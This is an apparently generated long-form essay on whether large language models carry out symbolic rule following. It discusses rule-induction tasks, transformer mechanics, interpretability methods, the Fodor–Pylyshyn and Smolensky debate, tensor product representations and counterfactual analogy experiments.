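# Human-like reasoning, symbolic processing and approximate rule following inside large language models

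## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, step after step, which word or piece of a word comes next. Its makers do not write rules of grammar, arithmetic or logic into it. They adjust billions of numerical weights until the predictions fit a very large body of text, and any rule the finished model follows comes from that training or from the text it is currently processing. A conventional computer program works differently: a programmer states a rule over variables, and the machine applies it to whatever values turn up. Researchers have argued about whether neural networks can do the same for almost as long as they have used such networks to model the mind, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*

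A small test makes the question concrete. A model receives three lines of text, the last one incomplete:

    iac ^ ilege ^ iac
    ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
    ks ^ ixe ^

The right continuation is "ks", because in both complete lines the third item repeats the first, a pattern that researchers write as ABA. If the lines had read "iac ^ ilege ^ ilege" and "ptest ^ yi ^ yi", the pattern would have been ABB and the right continuation "ixe". The example comes from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 models. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, gave the right answer 95% of the time after two examples. With ten examples, every model came close to perfect except the four versions of GPT-2, the oldest family in the set.

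Memorised associations between words, such as "pepper" following "salt and", cannot explain this case, although they could in principle account for much of what a language model does. Yang and colleagues drew the items at random and let no two examples in a prompt share one. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, repeated the task with items from a list of 72,000 entries, keeping those that a given model treats as a single unit. If only a tenth of the list survived that filter, it would still yield more than 50 million ordered pairs. A stronger reason is that the pair "ks, ixe" has two right answers, depending on the lines above it, so an association between "ks" and "ixe" could not determine which to give. The model has to get the rule from the examples. Wessel's figures for Gemma 2-2B, a much smaller model, fit this. It completed the ABA pattern in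 1% of cases with no examples, 17% with one, 93% with four and 99% with ten. Working out a general rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case is called rule induction.

What the random items exclude, however, is only knowledge about those particular items. At least three explanations survive.

1. The model performs an exact operation on variables. It represents "the third item is the same as the first" in a form that works identically for any items whatever.
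2. It performs an approximation to such an operation, which behaves mostly as if it ran on variables but still depends to some degree on the particular items, the format or the position.
3. It relies on a set of heuristics, partial rules that succeed because of some regularity in the prompts. "Copy whatever stands three tokens before the last caret" gives "ks" here, and would fail as soon as an item took up two tokens instead of one.

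Wessel concedes that the task is simple enough to amount to a three-column table with a copy operation, which makes the heuristic explanation more plausible. More than one explanation could also be correct. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that memorised fragments, shallow heuristics and compact general mechanisms coexist in the same model, so the useful question is which of them produces the answer on a given task.

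### The problem and the procedure

The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis help explain why 95% accuracy does not decide the matter. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) illustrate the levels with bird flight. Aerodynamics defines the problem that every bird has to solve, different species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring, and muscles, bones and feathers do the physical work.

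The problem in the ABA prompt is to produce the item that stands in the same relation to its line as the earlier third items did to theirs. A symbolic rule describes this problem perfectly whichever of the three explanations is true, because all three are claims about the procedure used to solve it. Griffiths and colleagues argue, against a long tradition in cognitive science, that behaviour can agree with logic without being produced by anything like the application of logical rules, though they grant that the inference is tempting. The agreement may show only that logic describes the problem correctly and that a quite different mechanism approximates the solution very well.

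Yang and colleagues think reliable success on the task already strongly suggests some form of symbol processing. The two positions are closer than they look, since "some form" covers approximations, and the papers share an author, Taylor Webb. The more cautious reading seems right, because accuracy on random items rules out a lookup table but doesn't establish which procedure the system uses instead. The 5% error rate doesn't show that the procedure is inexact either, since a system may have an exact operation but fail to use it. Ku and colleagues discuss this possibility as the difference between competence and performance.

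### The parts of a transformer

Finding the procedure requires looking inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into tokens. A token is the unit the model processes and produces, and can be a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, such as "ptest" or the caret. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,304 of them in Gemma 2-2B), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 26 in that model and 80 in Llama-3.1 70B.

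Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector at each position. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, every layer reads from it and adds to it, and at any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. If x is the vector that enters a layer, the vector that leaves it is

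x′ = x + a + m,

where a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m that of a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. A head at position i assigns a weight to position i and to every earlier one, according to how well a "query" vector computed at i matches a "key" vector computed at each of those positions. It then takes a "value" vector from each position, sums these vectors in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at i. ("Value" here is unrelated to the value of a variable.) Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from is separable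 from what it copies. In the example, the model must produce its answer at the final caret, so "ks" can influence the answer only if one or more heads carry the information to that position. Gemma 2-2B has 208 heads, and Llama-3.1 70B has more than 5,000.

Two further terms, variable and binding, come from the symbolic side. In the rule "the third item is A", A is a variable, a placeholder whose value is the item that fills it on a particular occasion, which is "iac" on the first line and "ks" on the third. Binding means recording which value belongs to which variable. Without it, a system could work out that the answer is "A" but not know which item to write. Yang and colleagues compare a bound variable to a pointer in a computer, an address that leads to content stored elsewhere. They trace the behaviour of Llama-3.1 70B to three successive groups of attention heads that appear to convert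 tokens into variables and back. They leave open whether those heads implement a symbolic procedure precisely or only approximate one, though in the first version of the paper they had called an approximation more likely.

### Looking inside

Anyone with a model's weights can record and overwrite any intermediate number, or activation, that the model computes. Outsiders can't do this when a company keeps its weights private, so most of the internal evidence is about open models, which are usually smaller or older than the best models of their day. Of the four methods that researchers use repeatedly, activation patching and ablation change the model's internal state and observe the effect, while probing and representational similarity analysis only measure that state. Ku and colleagues compare this to the difference between optogenetics, which controls neurons directly with light, and brain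 imaging, which finds correlations.

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state on one input with the same part from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component, such as the output of a single attention head, with the saved version. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating this across the model shows which components carry such information.

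Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying them in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs that component. These tests can give different results when an output depends on two heads working together. Restoring either head alone does nothing, so the sufficiency test misses both, but disrupting either one breaks the behaviour.

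For the patterns discussed here, the obvious pair is an ABA prompt and an ABB prompt. Patching between them detects only what differs between them, so Wessel points out that it may miss heads that serve both rules alike. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result is evidence only about the kind of prompt the experimenter used, which bears directly on claims of abstraction.

Ablation sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, to see whether the model can do without it. The method is imprecise when a head contributes to several things at once, such as recognising both the language of the sentence and the landmark, because ablation disturbs them all. It can also understate a component's importance, because other heads sometimes take over when one is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

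Probing tests what information an internal state contains. The researcher collects activations from many inputs, trains a separate, usually simple classifier to predict some property from them, and tests it on new inputs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used two vocabularies with no word in common, so that the pattern ABBA appeared as "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. They trained the probe on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, so it could not succeed by recognising the words. It recognised the patterns best from what the middle layers add to the residual stream, at roughly the depth where a second probe was less accurate at identifying the words themselves.

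But a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Belinkov (2021) treats this as a main limitation in *Probing Classifiers*. The classifier is trained separately from the model, so it may use information that plays no part in the model's predictions. It may also memorise its training data. One check is to train a second probe on the same activations with randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the original result is better evidence about the probe than about the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care over what one may conclude from the presence of information in a network.

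In representational similarity analysis, the researcher measures how similar the model's activations are for every pair of inputs and arranges the results in a square table. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the method in its original setting, the study of brain activity. A hypothesis predicts what the table should look like. If a head represents variables, two prompts whose answer is A should produce similar activations even when the items differ. If it represents tokens, prompts with the same item should produce similar activations whatever role the item plays. Real tables can show both patterns at once, so the method is useful for detecting partial abstraction. Because it compares tables rather than individual units, it can also compare a model with a brain without matching artificial neurons to biological ones. Like probing, it cannot establish that the model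 depends on the representations it finds.

### Symbolic and human-like

Yang and colleagues open by asking whether language models are capable of "structured human-like reasoning" or merely mimic it. Structured, or symbolic, reasoning can differ from human reasoning. A mechanism is symbolic if it operates on variables regardless of their values, and people don't do this reliably. For example, many people will say that "roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water" because the conclusion is true. Psychologists call a change in accuracy that comes from what the premises are about a content effect. Ku and colleagues report that language models show content effects too.

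A model's reasoning might therefore be symbolic, human-like, both or neither. It might be both if human thought ultimately relies on exact operations over variables and the model has acquired the same ones. Experiments in which infants learned ABA-type patterns have long been used to argue that human thought works this way. A model might instead be symbolic but unlike us, as a theorem prover is, checking the form of an argument regardless of its content. Or it might be human-like without being fully symbolic, if minds and models both rely on approximations that let content influence their reasoning. The first version of Yang and colleagues' paper suggests this possibility, and Griffiths and colleagues favour something close to it.

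A model's reasoning might also be neither human-like nor symbolic. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is the more common number in text. An exact counting procedure would not behave that way, and a person probably would not either.

The two questions also call for different evidence. Researchers can test how symbolic a mechanism is without data from people, by changing the items while keeping the rule and by intervening on the internal state. A claim of human likeness needs data from people on the same task, preferably including their mistakes and response times as well as their scores. Even a close match would leave doubt, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. How far a match in behaviour requires a match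 in mechanism is one of the open problems that Griffiths and colleagues list.

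## What full symbolic processing requires, and how a network can fall short of it

To test whether a model performs exact operations on variables, we first need to define what that means. Most of the criteria come from an older dispute about connectionism, which explains the mind using neural networks. Its best-known critics, Fodor and Pylyshyn, were writing about networks that were tiny by present standards, but they described the alternative fairly carefully in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They call a mind or machine "Classical" if it meets two conditions. First, its representations have parts, as a sentence has words, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are arranged. Second, its operations apply to a representation because of its form. For example, an operation that turns anything of the form "P and Q" into P works as well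 on "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" as on "A and B".

Fodor and Pylyshyn take these conditions literally. The structure of an expression must correspond to a physical structure, which must cause the behaviour. They contrast this with the labels in a network diagram. A researcher may write "A and B" beside a unit, but the unit has no parts to match those in the label, and erasing the label would not change how the network runs. The names researchers give to attention heads call for the same caution. A name that mentions variables is a hypothesis about what the head does, and only interventions can support it.

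Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had already given a broader account, which *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) summarises. In their account, symbols are distinct physical patterns that combine into expressions, and processes create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can designate something inside or outside the system. If it designates a procedure, the system can interpret it, that is, carry out the procedure. Newell and Simon proposed that such a system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

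Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a symbolic system need not store its rules as explicit expressions, like the lines of a program. All its rules can be wired in, so long as the data it works on have explicit structure. In the case of the ABA and ABB prompts, a model could have the ability to copy an item built into its weights, with no statement of a rule anywhere. But which item to copy changes from one prompt to the next, so the model's internal state has to record which rule is in force.

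### The requirements one by one

These accounts yield four requirements. The first is content independence, which means that an operation works the same way whatever values fill its variables. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who defends the symbolic view, gave an example of its failure in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). A network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it tends to answer 1110, whereas most people would conclude from the same examples that the output equals the input. Standard training changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the connections from the last digit, which is always 0 in training, never change, and the output unit for that digit learns only to produce 0. The network has learned to copy each of the other three digits separately, and this learning does not carry over to the fourth.

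A network can also solve one problem and fail another of the same logical form. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a mind that infers "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a similar sentence naming four people, but not from one naming three. They argue that a network of unstructured units could behave this way, because the unit for the three-person sentence has no structural relation to the units for the other two sentences.

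Exact binding means that the system keeps track of which item is in which place and retrieves the same item it stored. Some connectionists had proposed representing a thought as a set of features that each combine an item with a role, so that "John loves Mary" becomes {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the set becomes ambiguous when the system adds the thought that Bill hates Sally. It then contains John-agent, Bill-agent, loves, hates, Mary-patient and Sally-patient, which also represents the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but the system would then need about as many features as the language has sentences. When binding fails, the system typically gives the right items in the wrong places.

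The third requirement is that roles and fillers combine freely, so that any item that can fill one role can fill every other role of the same type. Binding alone doesn't guarantee this, because a system could bind every pair it has met and still be unable to form new ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the resulting pattern of abilities systematicity. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have this problem. A network would have it if it handled a word correctly as the object of a sentence, where it had often seen the word, but made mistakes when the same word was the subject.

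Repeated composition, finally, means that the result of one operation can serve as the input to another, without loss and as often as memory allows. A system that lacks it can do each step correctly on its own but gets worse as the steps accumulate or the structure deepens. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks could not meet this requirement even in principle, but their argument has lost much of its force since transformers appeared. They pointed out that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, gets more memory when someone adds tape, which leaves its program unchanged, whereas a network gets more memory only when someone adds units, which changes the connections that make up its program. In a transformer, however, a longer text gives the attention heads more vectors to read from without changing the weights. Griffiths and colleagues accordingly describe transformers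 as implementing something like the memory addressing of a conventional computer. The number of layers is still fixed, which limits how many successive operations the model can perform before it produces a token.

A system can meet all four requirements without behaving in an all-or-none way. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that a symbolic system can choose among its rules by continuously varying strengths, and that many practical programs of their time did so. A model that assigns "ks" a probability of 95% could therefore still meet the requirements. Fodor and Pylyshyn use valid inference as their main example because logicians understand it better than other kinds of reasoning, but they don't hold that people reason with strict logic.

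### Three positions on networks and symbols

David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the revival of neural networks in the 1980s, thought that cognition could largely be explained without symbols. One of their arguments concerns exceptions to rules. English speakers say "walked" but also "went", and a theory with explicit rules needs one mechanism for regular forms and another for irregular ones. Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that learned both from the statistical relation between the sounds of verbs and their past tenses. If a single process produces both regular and irregular forms, the rule seems to summarise what the process does rather than be part of it.

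They also pointed to the limits of human ability. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although a grammar with a rule for embedding one clause in another can generate it. On this view, a theory should explain the limited skill people have rather than the unlimited skill the grammar describes. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that other nested sentences are easy, such as the nursery rhyme's "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". The hard ones may overload memory, which would explain why people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper.

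The reply that errors come from limits on memory or attention is a good one, but a defender of symbols could use it to excuse almost any error. It explains errors only if they follow the demands on memory or attention. GPT-4's errors in counting letters don't follow those demands, since it counts 30 letters more reliably than 29 even though counting 29 takes no more memory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that a network able to do what people do must implement a symbol system, and Marcus took a similar view of operations on variables. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that if a network's representations have no internal structure, it is an accident if the network can represent both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", and minds with arbitrary gaps like this should be common. If the representations do have structure and the network's operations respond to it, they argue, then the network is a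 symbol system built from unusual parts, and the symbolic theory explains how it thinks. A designer could wire a network by hand so that every unit for one sentence came with a unit for its reverse, but Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this only stipulates systematicity, the link between being able to represent one sentence and being able to represent the other. In their view, an explanation has to name the mechanism that guarantees this link, and the only one they knew of was a symbol system.

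Critics attacked both halves of the dilemma. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object that connectionists had made many attempts to give networks structured representations, so structure cannot be the main difference between the two camps. *Connectionism and the language of thought* traces the whole dilemma to a misunderstanding, which it also finds in the idea that thought has its own language. The second half of the dilemma seems weaker, because it assumes that a network with structured representations must have exactly the structure of a symbol system and excludes the possibility that a network could only approximate that structure.

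*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) compares symbolic theories of the mind to classical mechanics and network theories to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics describes large objects very well, but the laws of the smaller scale are the accurate ones, and the classical description holds only to the extent that quantum effects are negligible. Similarly, Smolensky argues, a network satisfies many weak numerical constraints at once, and under suitable conditions the outcome looks as if hard rules had produced it.

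In Smolensky's networks, context alters the symbol itself, so the networks only approximate symbolic processing. For example, subtracting a network's representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee leaves a representation of coffee. This representation includes features such as "brown liquid contacting porcelain", which would be missing if the example had used a can with coffee. The network therefore has a family of similar coffee vectors, one for each context, whereas a symbolic program would have a single symbol that stays the same when the symbols around it change. Because the vectors are similar, they can function approximately as one symbol.

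Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this would ruin inference. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This argument is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. If the meanings are merely similar, we need an account of how similar they must be to preserve truth, and Fodor and Pylyshyn saw none. This is a serious objection for long chains of inference, where an approximate system could go wrong after several steps. It is weaker for arguments as short as the turtle example, because a small shift in meaning may not change the answer.

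Smolensky also offers a criterion that may be the most useful for telling the positions apart. To predict what a system will do, one can work at the highest level at which it can be described exactly and ignore everything below. For an ordinary program, this is the level of symbols, so the voltages can be ignored. For the networks Smolensky has in mind, a symbolic description approximates conscious rule following well and intuition only roughly, and exact prediction requires the network's numerical values. For a language model, the question is whether a description in terms of variables and their values predicts every answer, including mistakes, or whether some answers depend on the exact vectors.

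One could also end the dispute by redefining its terms. Rosenbloom proposes that a symbol is any indivisible element that is distinct from others, and that it may have numbers attached. An ordinary neural network is then a "hybrid symbol system", since each of its units is such an element and its activation is the number. This lets Rosenbloom count the success of neural networks as evidence for a revised version of Newell and Simon's hypothesis. But every network qualifies, including the one that turns 1111 into 1110, so the definition can't distinguish a model that follows a rule exactly from one that doesn't. Rosenbloom deliberately leaves aside whether networks have symbols in the traditional sense, and thinks that question can't be resolved without further evidence.

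### When behaviour stopped settling the question

The argument that the human mind uses symbols has always been an inference from behaviour. People combine ideas freely, produce new sentences and learn from few examples, and for a long time only symbolic systems could do these things. Griffiths and colleagues argue that the inference no longer works because neural networks can now do them too. In one analysis, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure not found in its training data. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in their training data. Small networks have learned to infer and combine rules after training on many related learning problems, and they reproduce people's departures from the rules better than purely symbolic models do.

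Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge limits to the evidence. Misspellings or unusual capitalisation can change how a language model responds to a dangerous request, and image models have trouble with rare combinations and with assigning properties to the right objects. The architecture alone doesn't explain the successes either. Networks that learn from scratch on perfectly systematic data often fail to generalise systematically, and the abilities appear with scale or with training that specifically rewards them. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could object that systematic generalisation is still not guaranteed, since different training would have produced a network with gaps. But it is not obvious that people have such a guarantee either. Children also encounter symbolic systems, especially at school, though Griffiths and colleagues stress that this experience is very different from training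 on computer code.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument works only if the networks are not themselves symbol systems. If a language model turned out to implement exact operations on variables, its success would be another case of symbols producing the behaviour, and would not count against Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this. They say that support for symbolic theories of mental processes must now come from new kinds of evidence, or from showing that networks succeed by implementing symbolic systems, and they expect the truth to lie somewhere between implementation and elimination. They do not claim that symbols are irrelevant. The networks they discuss learned from language, mathematics and code, and explaining what such a network approximates requires describing those symbolic systems.

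### Storing a structure in a vector

How a network could come close to a symbol system without being one is easier to see in a small calculation. The tensor product representation, which Smolensky introduced in 1990, is a way of storing a structure in a vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, who report that formulas of this type closely approximate the internal vectors of several large language models, define it as follows. Each item in the structure, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. In "cats chase dogs" the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. The tensor product f ⊗ r binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in f by every number in r. The results form a grid with a row for each number in f and a column for each number in r. The whole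 structure is the sum of these grids:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃ + …

If the network only added the three word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. Multiplying each word vector by a vector for its role before adding them gives the two sentences different representations.

Suppose now that a network has three roles, each with a vector of two numbers and of length 1:

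r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8), r₃ = (0.6, −0.8).

It stores a filler A in role 1 and a filler B in role 2. The grid has two columns:

first column = A + 0.6B
second column = 0.8B

Neither column contains A by itself, but A equals the first column minus 0.75 times the second, and B equals 1.25 times the second. These formulas recover the fillers exactly, whatever A and B are, so content independence and exact binding both hold. In general, according to McCoy and colleagues, a linear formula can recover each filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

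Then the network stores B in role 3 as well. The columns become

first column = A + 0.6B + 0.6B = A + 1.2B
second column = 0.8B − 0.8B = 0

The grid is now the same as if role 1 held the single filler A + 1.2B and the other roles were empty, because r₂ + r₃ = 1.2r₁. Three vectors of two numbers each are always linearly dependent. If the fillers are single numbers, the first column is 3.4 both when A = 1 and B = 2 and when A = 2.2 and B = 1. The grid is identical in both cases, so no readout that has to work for arbitrary fillers can recover A.

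If a researcher tested this network only on structures with two occupied roles, it would seem to work. Any two of the three role vectors are independent, so for each pair some formula recovers both fillers perfectly. The only sign of a problem is that the formula depends on the pair. If B is in role 3 instead of role 2, the formula that gave A before gives A + 1.2B. A network with one fixed readout would therefore fail on some pairs. One that adjusted its readout to the roles in use would pass every test with two items but fail with three.

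The breakdown may be only partial. Suppose the network only ever receives 0 and 1 as fillers. The first column is then 0, 1, 1.2 or 2.2, depending on the values of A and B. Since these four numbers differ, a readout fitted to them recovers A every time, but it would fail if a filler had some other value. McCoy and colleagues note that recovery can remain highly accurate in practice even when the roles are not independent. The example shows that such accuracy may depend on the fillers having familiar values. A network that follows the rule only for those values is only approximately symbolic.

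Vectors of realistic size can hold more fillers, but they still run out of room. Each of Gemma 2-2B's vectors has 2,304 numbers, so if a filler takes 100, a vector allows exact linear recovery of at most 23 arbitrary fillers. Nesting uses up the space faster. If a structure has two roles, and each role can hold another structure of the same kind, the grid doubles in size with every level, from 100 numbers for a single filler to 1,600 at four levels and 3,200 at five, which is more than one vector can hold. Solving the problem of John, Mary, Bill and Sally also requires nested roles, because "agent" has to become "agent of the first clause". A transformer can spread a structure over the vectors at many positions, so no single vector has to hold all of it. But the limit still applies at the last position, which whatever determines the next token must reach.

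### Approximate parts and exact machines

One objection to this standard is that no physical machine meets it. Voltages fluctuate, memory is finite, and stray particles occasionally change stored bits. If a laptop still counts as a symbol system, the objection runs, so should a network that is right 99% of the time. In discussing a related argument, Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that the VAX, a common computer of the period, is also a network in which electrical activity spreads among units that behave roughly like thresholds. They add that it is still a conventional symbolic machine at the level at which it processes representations.

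The VAX is exact at that level because digital circuits restore their signals. In one long-standard family of chips, a circuit treats any input below 0.8 volts as 0 and any input above 2 volts as 1, but outputs at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. If a signal drifts slightly between circuits, the next circuit's output is therefore back within the proper range, and small errors do not add up. Without restoration, a signal that lost 1% of its strength at each step would fall to 45% of its original strength after 80 steps, the number of layers in Llama-3.1 70B.

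Digital machines still fail occasionally, but the failures are rare and have little to do with what the symbols mean. A processor adds just as reliably when the answer is an uncommon number. So by Smolensky's criterion, a symbol-level description is enough to predict what a working computer will do. The objection shows that exactness is a property of a machine at a certain level of description and that something has to produce it, but it doesn't show that being right 99% of the time is equivalent to being exact.

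Some parts of a transformer could play a similar role. An attention head turns its scores into weights using exponentials, so a position whose score is well above the rest receives nearly all the weight. If one position scores 10 points higher than each of 100 others, it receives 1/(1 + 100e⁻¹⁰), or 99.5%, of the weight, which is close to a discrete choice. With 100,000 other positions, the same lead yields only 18%. The choice therefore becomes less discrete as the text gets longer, unless the lead grows too. Even a perfectly discrete choice restores only the position to copy from, because the head still passes on any error in the vector at that position.

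The small network in each layer could correct the content. The function

10·max(0, x − 0.45) − 10·max(0, x − 0.55)

returns 0 for every x below 0.45 and 1 for every x above 0.55, so it would clean up a noisy 0 or 1 much as a digital circuit does. Networks can compute functions of this form, or smooth versions of them. But a layer adds to the residual stream and does not overwrite it. To turn a stored 0.9 into 1, it has to add exactly the missing 0.1, for each quantity that needs correcting. Nothing in the architecture prevents training from finding such corrections, and nothing ensures that it will, whereas in a digital computer the engineers build restoration into every gate.

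Full restoration does occur at the output. When the model chooses a token, it discards the probabilities, and the next step starts from the stored vector for that token. The vector for "ks" is the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. A wrong choice becomes as definite as a right one, like a flipped bit in a computer's memory. But this reset happens once per token, not once per layer. A model that works through a problem in writing therefore gets many resets, while one that answers at once has to carry all its intermediate results through the layers as continuous vectors.

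## Behavioural tests that change the content and keep the rule

Of the four requirements for full symbolic processing, content independence is the easiest to test from outside. A researcher changes the names, numbers or letters in a problem whose answer follows from a rule, then compares accuracy on the two versions. Accuracy should stay the same if the system applies the same operation to any values, but should fall as the content becomes less familiar if the system relies on similar problems from its training. The test needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights are private.

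The prediction of no drop assumes that the model can read the new material. Suppose a model misreads an unfamiliar symbol 1% of the time, and each problem contains 12 of them. If the misreadings are independent, about 11% of the problems will contain at least one, and accuracy may fall by that much even if the model applies the rule perfectly. Researchers therefore often test separately whether the model can handle the new material, or give the changed problems to people to check that the change hasn't made the problems harder.

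### Letter strings in altered alphabets

One long dispute concerns puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying analogy. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what does "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to 57 students and to GPT-3, which had no training on the task, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

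But the ordinary alphabet is all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have been imitating sequences it had seen. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in *Response* (2023) by telling the model to use a fictional alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z". In this alphabet, the letter after "b" is "f", but the rule "replace the last letter with the next one" stays the same. They also tried puzzles in which the letters were two steps apart. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type.

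Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic version of the test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They built 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of non-letter symbols, and recruited 263 people for comparison. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models got worse, most of all with symbols. This contrast faded on harder puzzles, where people scored between 26% and 36% and the models scored lower still. Accuracy that low has little room to fall when the alphabet changes, so the comparison on harder puzzles provides little evidence about content independence.

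Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of digits with one cell missing. Replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 81% to 79%. Moving the empty cell from its usual place at the bottom right lowered it to 48%, although GPT-4 correctly located the empty cell in all nine trials of a separate check. People were at least as accurate with the cell moved as with it in its usual place. A test that changes only the symbols can therefore miss a dependence on layout.

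Webb and his co-authors answered that the altered alphabets test counting. They argued that a solver has to work out the positions of two letters in an unfamiliar alphabet to see how they are related, and that language models count badly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, report that GPT-4 solved 22% of the puzzles without code but did about as well as people when it could write and run code. It used the code only to look up positions, without being told to. When it had the code facility but was told not to use it, it solved 22.5%. When they asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were, for distances of up to two steps in either direction, it was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing within that range.

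Lewis and Mitchell reject this explanation. They argue that a solver only needs to know what "next" means in the alphabet provided, not that "b" is the sixth letter, and that GPT-4 showed it knew this by naming the next letter correctly every time in their checks. They add that the code turned the puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, such as 5 6 7 8 becoming 5 6 7 9. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by translating them into familiar ones.

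The two findings are compatible. GPT-4 could produce the next letter when asked for it, but usually could not tell how two given letters were related. The puzzle requires both, because the solver has to notice that "e" is the successor of "d" before applying that relation elsewhere. The dispute is therefore about whether noticing the relation is part of reasoning by analogy or only supplies its input. The code experiment used only 120 puzzles, but it is good evidence that GPT-4 could find and transfer the rule once it had the positions. Still, a system that notices the relation in one alphabet and misses it in another is not content independent as a whole, whichever part fails.

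Some answers scored as errors also followed a rule. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 version of the paper gives the example of "x k l y w" changing to "x y l k w" in the fictional alphabet. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For "h r q a j", sorting gives "j r q a h", while swapping gives "h a q r j", which is scored as wrong. In the published version, 38% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule like this, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

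These results cover models from 2020 to 2024. In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi ran the scrambled-alphabet puzzles on five newer models, with 600 puzzles for each step size (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*).

| Model | Correct, one-step puzzles | Correct, two-step puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
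| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

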